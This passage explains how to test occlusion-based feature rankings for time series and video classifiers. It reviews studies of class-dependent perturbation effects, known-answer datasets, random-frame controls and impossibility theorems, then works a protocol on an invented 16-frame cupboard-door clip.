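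Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, using five ranking methods and two kinds of network on four datasets, including FordA. They found that a check can work well for one class and hardly at all for another, and that the fills with the best average results often had the largest differences between classes. They suspect that networks associate certain fill values with certain classes. In the kettle example, replacing part of an "off" series with zeros can only strengthen the prediction, however good the ranking is.

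The proposed remedy starts from the degradation score, which is the same subtraction as SRG. It averages the scores of the two classes and subtracts half the difference between them. If one class scores 1 and the other 0, the average is 0.5, the penalty is 0.5 and the adjusted score is 0. The penalty reflects the imbalance, but two classes that both score 0 would also get an adjusted score of 0. Reporting one score per class is simpler and keeps all the information.

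### Data with known answers

With artificial data, testers can check a ranking without a substitute because they know where the evidence is. Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, built eight datasets of noisy series with 150 time steps. Each series contained one pattern, such as a pulse or a wave, at a random position. Compared with class 0, the pattern in class 1 was twice as strong in four of the datasets and twice as long (60 steps instead of 30) in the other four.

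They scored each ranking by the area under the precision–recall curve, corrected for how much of the series the pattern fills:

corrected area = (area − p) / (1 − p)

Here p is the share of time steps inside the pattern. An area of 0.70 becomes 0.50 for a 60-step pattern (p = 0.4) and 0.625 for a 30-step pattern (p = 0.2), because the shorter pattern is harder to find.

Occlusion and two gradient methods together found the pattern better in class 1 in seven of the eight datasets. Baer and colleagues compared these results with degradation scores from deletion checks that used zeros or noise as the substitute. The two measures correlated only weakly and often disagreed about which class had the better rankings. A ranking can therefore pass a deletion check without locating the pattern, or fail one despite locating it.

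The known positions aren't necessarily more trustworthy than the curves, because they show where the designers put the evidence, which isn't always where the model finds it. Suppose a network learns to answer "class 1" when it detects a strong pattern and "class 0" otherwise. For a series in class 0, the network relies on the absence of a strong pattern across the whole series rather than on the weak pattern placed there. A ranking might therefore score low on class 0 because the known positions are the wrong reference for this network.

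A planted cue reduces this doubt if the tester confirms that the model uses it. In *ReFoCUS*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained a program to choose up to 32 frames of a long video for a video language model. In one test, they planted a single frame with the information needed to answer a question, at different positions in videos of different lengths. The program concentrated its choices on that frame, while picking frames at regular intervals often missed it. To adapt this to an occlusion test, a tester would first run the model with and without the planted frame. If the answer changes, the frame should rank near the top; otherwise, the clip can't serve as a check.

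### Comparison with randomly chosen frames

On real clips, a tester can at least check whether the top-ranked frames matter more than random ones. Lee and colleagues ran their program 64 times per video and recorded which frames it chose most often. They then blurred these frames until almost nothing was visible, and separately blurred the same number of random frames. The language model's accuracy fell far more when the most frequently chosen frames were blurred.

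Both conditions use the same fill, so a general reaction to blurred frames can't explain the difference. But if the chosen frames are close together, they have fewer intact neighbours than scattered random frames, so random groups with the same spacing would be a fairer control.

In *When, Where, and Why*, the study of faces in video, blurring the top-ranked frame changed the model's answer 1.28 to 1.76 times as often as blurring random frames. Blurring the tenth of the picture with the most attention changed the answer 1.44 to 1.93 times as often as blurring random regions of equal area. The frame ranking came from gradients, so blurring tests it with a different operation and the check isn't circular.

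*When, Where, and Why* also reports two checks that need no fill. The researchers smoothed the frame scores over windows of three widths and correlated the resulting rankings. The average correlations were 0.39 to 0.46, which the paper calls consistent, but that seems generous because all three rankings come from the same scores. They also replaced the weights in more and more of the network's layers with random ones. A ranking that stays the same after this must come from the video or the method, not from what the network learned. Here the correlation with the original ranking fell from 1 to between −0.12 and −0.22. A ranking that fails this check is useless as an explanation, but passing shows only that the ranking depends on the trained weights.

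### From a ranking to a stated reason

After finding that frame 13 ranks first, people usually go on to say why it mattered, and that explanation needs its own evidence. For example, in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017), Greydanus and colleagues studied programs that play Atari games and have two outputs, the probabilities of the next actions and an estimate of the future score. They blurred a small patch of the screen, recorded how much each output changed, and repeated this across the screen to map each patch's importance. They describe the blur as adding uncertainty about that part of the screen. Importance is proportional to the square of the change, so the map shows where the program is sensitive but not whether a patch made an action more or less likely.

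Other players estimate the value of each action, which makes their outputs harder to interpret. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) points out that each estimate combines how good the situation is with how good the action is. Suppose the values are 5 for "left" and 3 for "right", and blurring a patch lowers them to 3 and 1. The value of "left" drops by 2, but the player still prefers it to "right" by the same margin. Measuring the change in the difference between the two values would avoid mistaking this drop for a weaker preference.

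Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed how researchers used such maps and found that the explanations were often subjective and impossible to refute. They turned the explanations into hypotheses and tested them by changing the game itself. For example, if a map highlights the score display, someone might conclude that the player uses its score to choose a strategy. A tester can check this by changing only the displayed number. If the player goes on as before, the explanation is wrong, even though blurring the display affected the output.

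Changing the game keeps the screen looking like the game and isolates the property named in the explanation, whereas blurring the display removes the number but also leaves a smudge. Atrey and colleagues conclude that the maps are better for exploring than for explaining. It also seems right to use a ranking of frames this way, as a guide to what to change next.

### What the impossibility theorems cover

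In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), Bilodeau and colleagues prove a limit on methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and a reference output. It is linear if its scores for the sum of two models equal the sum of its scores for each model. Shapley values have both properties.

By the theorem, a sufficiently rich class of models includes a model for every combination of a feature's score and the output's response to a small change in that feature. The score alone therefore doesn't show whether a small increase in the feature would raise or lower the output, and a test based only on the score does no better than guessing.

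Leave-one-out occlusion is linear if the tester scores raw outputs, but the maximum and product models showed that it isn't complete, so the theorem as stated doesn't apply to it. A similar limit does apply, because each score uses only two outputs, one on the original clip and one on the altered clip. Suppose a model outputs 0.90 at a frame's present brightness and 0.55 when the frame is black. The score is 0.35 whether the output would rise or fall if the frame became slightly brighter. The score still measures exactly how much the output changes when the frame turns black.

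*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a different limit, which applies even to some very simple functions. With just one group of correlated features, scores for single features can't represent these functions, but scores for groups can. This is another reason to test similar video frames together.

### A protocol, worked on one clip

No single check can establish that a ranking is right, so a report should show how much the ranking depends on the tester's choices. Blücher and colleagues measured how much several of these choices affect how well a network recognises an image after random parts are removed. The typical spread was 0.188 for the fill, 0.074 for the number of regions, 0.055 for the network and 0.037 for the shape of the regions. These figures come from photographs, but they are a reason to vary the substitute first and the window width second.

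Take a 16-frame clip in which a cupboard door stands open in frames 1–10, swings shut in frames 11–12 and stays shut. The tester scores the logit for "closing" minus the logit for "opening" and replaces two frames at a time with black, with the clip median, and with frames from other clips. The last column averages ten random draws. All the numbers are invented:

| Frames replaced | Black | Clip median | Frames from other clips |
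|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 1.60 | 0.06 | 0.40 |
| 3–4 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.35 |
| 5–6 | 0.45 | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| 7–8 | 0.40 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| 9–10 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| 11–12 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| 13–14 | 1.50 | 1.20 | 1.45 |
| 15–16 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.75 |

**Rank correlation.** Spearman's coefficient measures how well two rankings agree:

ρ = 1 − 6 · Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here d is the difference between a window's two ranks and n is the number of windows. The result is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. In this clip it is 0.67 for black and the median, 0.76 for black and other clips, and 0.90 for the median and other clips. With only eight windows, the coefficient for two random orders has a standard deviation of 0.38, so 0.67 is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems. It also does not show the most important disagreement, which is that frames 1–2 rank first with black and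 fifth with both other fills. A report should therefore give the top few windows for each fill as well as the coefficients.

Suppose a window's score varies between random fills with a standard deviation of 0.30. The average over ten fills then has a standard error of about 0.09. Frames 13–14 lead by 0.60, far more than chance would produce. Frames 11–12 and 15–16 differ by only 0.10, so their order isn't settled. Repeating the test with a second batch of random fills shows how reliable the scores are, as in the ultrasound study.

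**Window width.** With frames from other clips as substitutes, four-frame windows score 0.80, 0.60, 1.60 and 2.30, so the end of the clip still matters most. Replacing all ten frames that show the open door lowers the score by 2.60, while the drops from replacing the five pairs separately add up to only 1.85. Each pair's score understates the importance of the open door because the other pairs still show it.

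As a control, the effect of replacing frames 13–14 can be compared with the average effect of replacing each of the other seven pairs. It exceeds that average by 0.75 when the substitute is black, 0.94 when it is the median and 0.96 when it is frames from other clips. The other pairs contain evidence too, so this comparison probably understates the effect of frames 13–14.

The three fills, two widths and the ten-frame group take 157 runs, including the original clip. With two more runs, the tester can explain the disagreement about frames 1–2. Frames 1–4 look almost the same, so the tester swaps frames 1–2 with frames 3–4, runs the new clip, and runs it again with its first two frames black. If the black opening again lowers the score by about 1.6, the effect comes from the position of the black frames, since they now replace the original frames 3–4.

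The tester can now report that frames 13–14 support "closing" over "opening", because their score is large with every fill and ranks first or second each time. The classifier also reacts strongly to a clip that starts with black frames, but that reaction isn't evidence about the content of frames 1–2. Those frames score near zero with the median fill, which doesn't show that they are irrelevant, since the median frame also shows an open door.

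Schlegel and Keim recommend using several fills and aggregating the results. Using several fills is good advice, but averaging the results here would give frames 1–2 a score of 0.69, which doesn't represent the result of any of the three tests. If no window had stayed near the top with every fill, the tester could still publish each ranking and name the fill used, but shouldn't claim to know which frames the classifier relies on.

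Even the result for frames 13–14 doesn't establish that the shut door caused it. Testing that claim requires a new recording of the same scene in which the door stops halfway, and a prediction, written down beforehand, of how the classifier's output will change.
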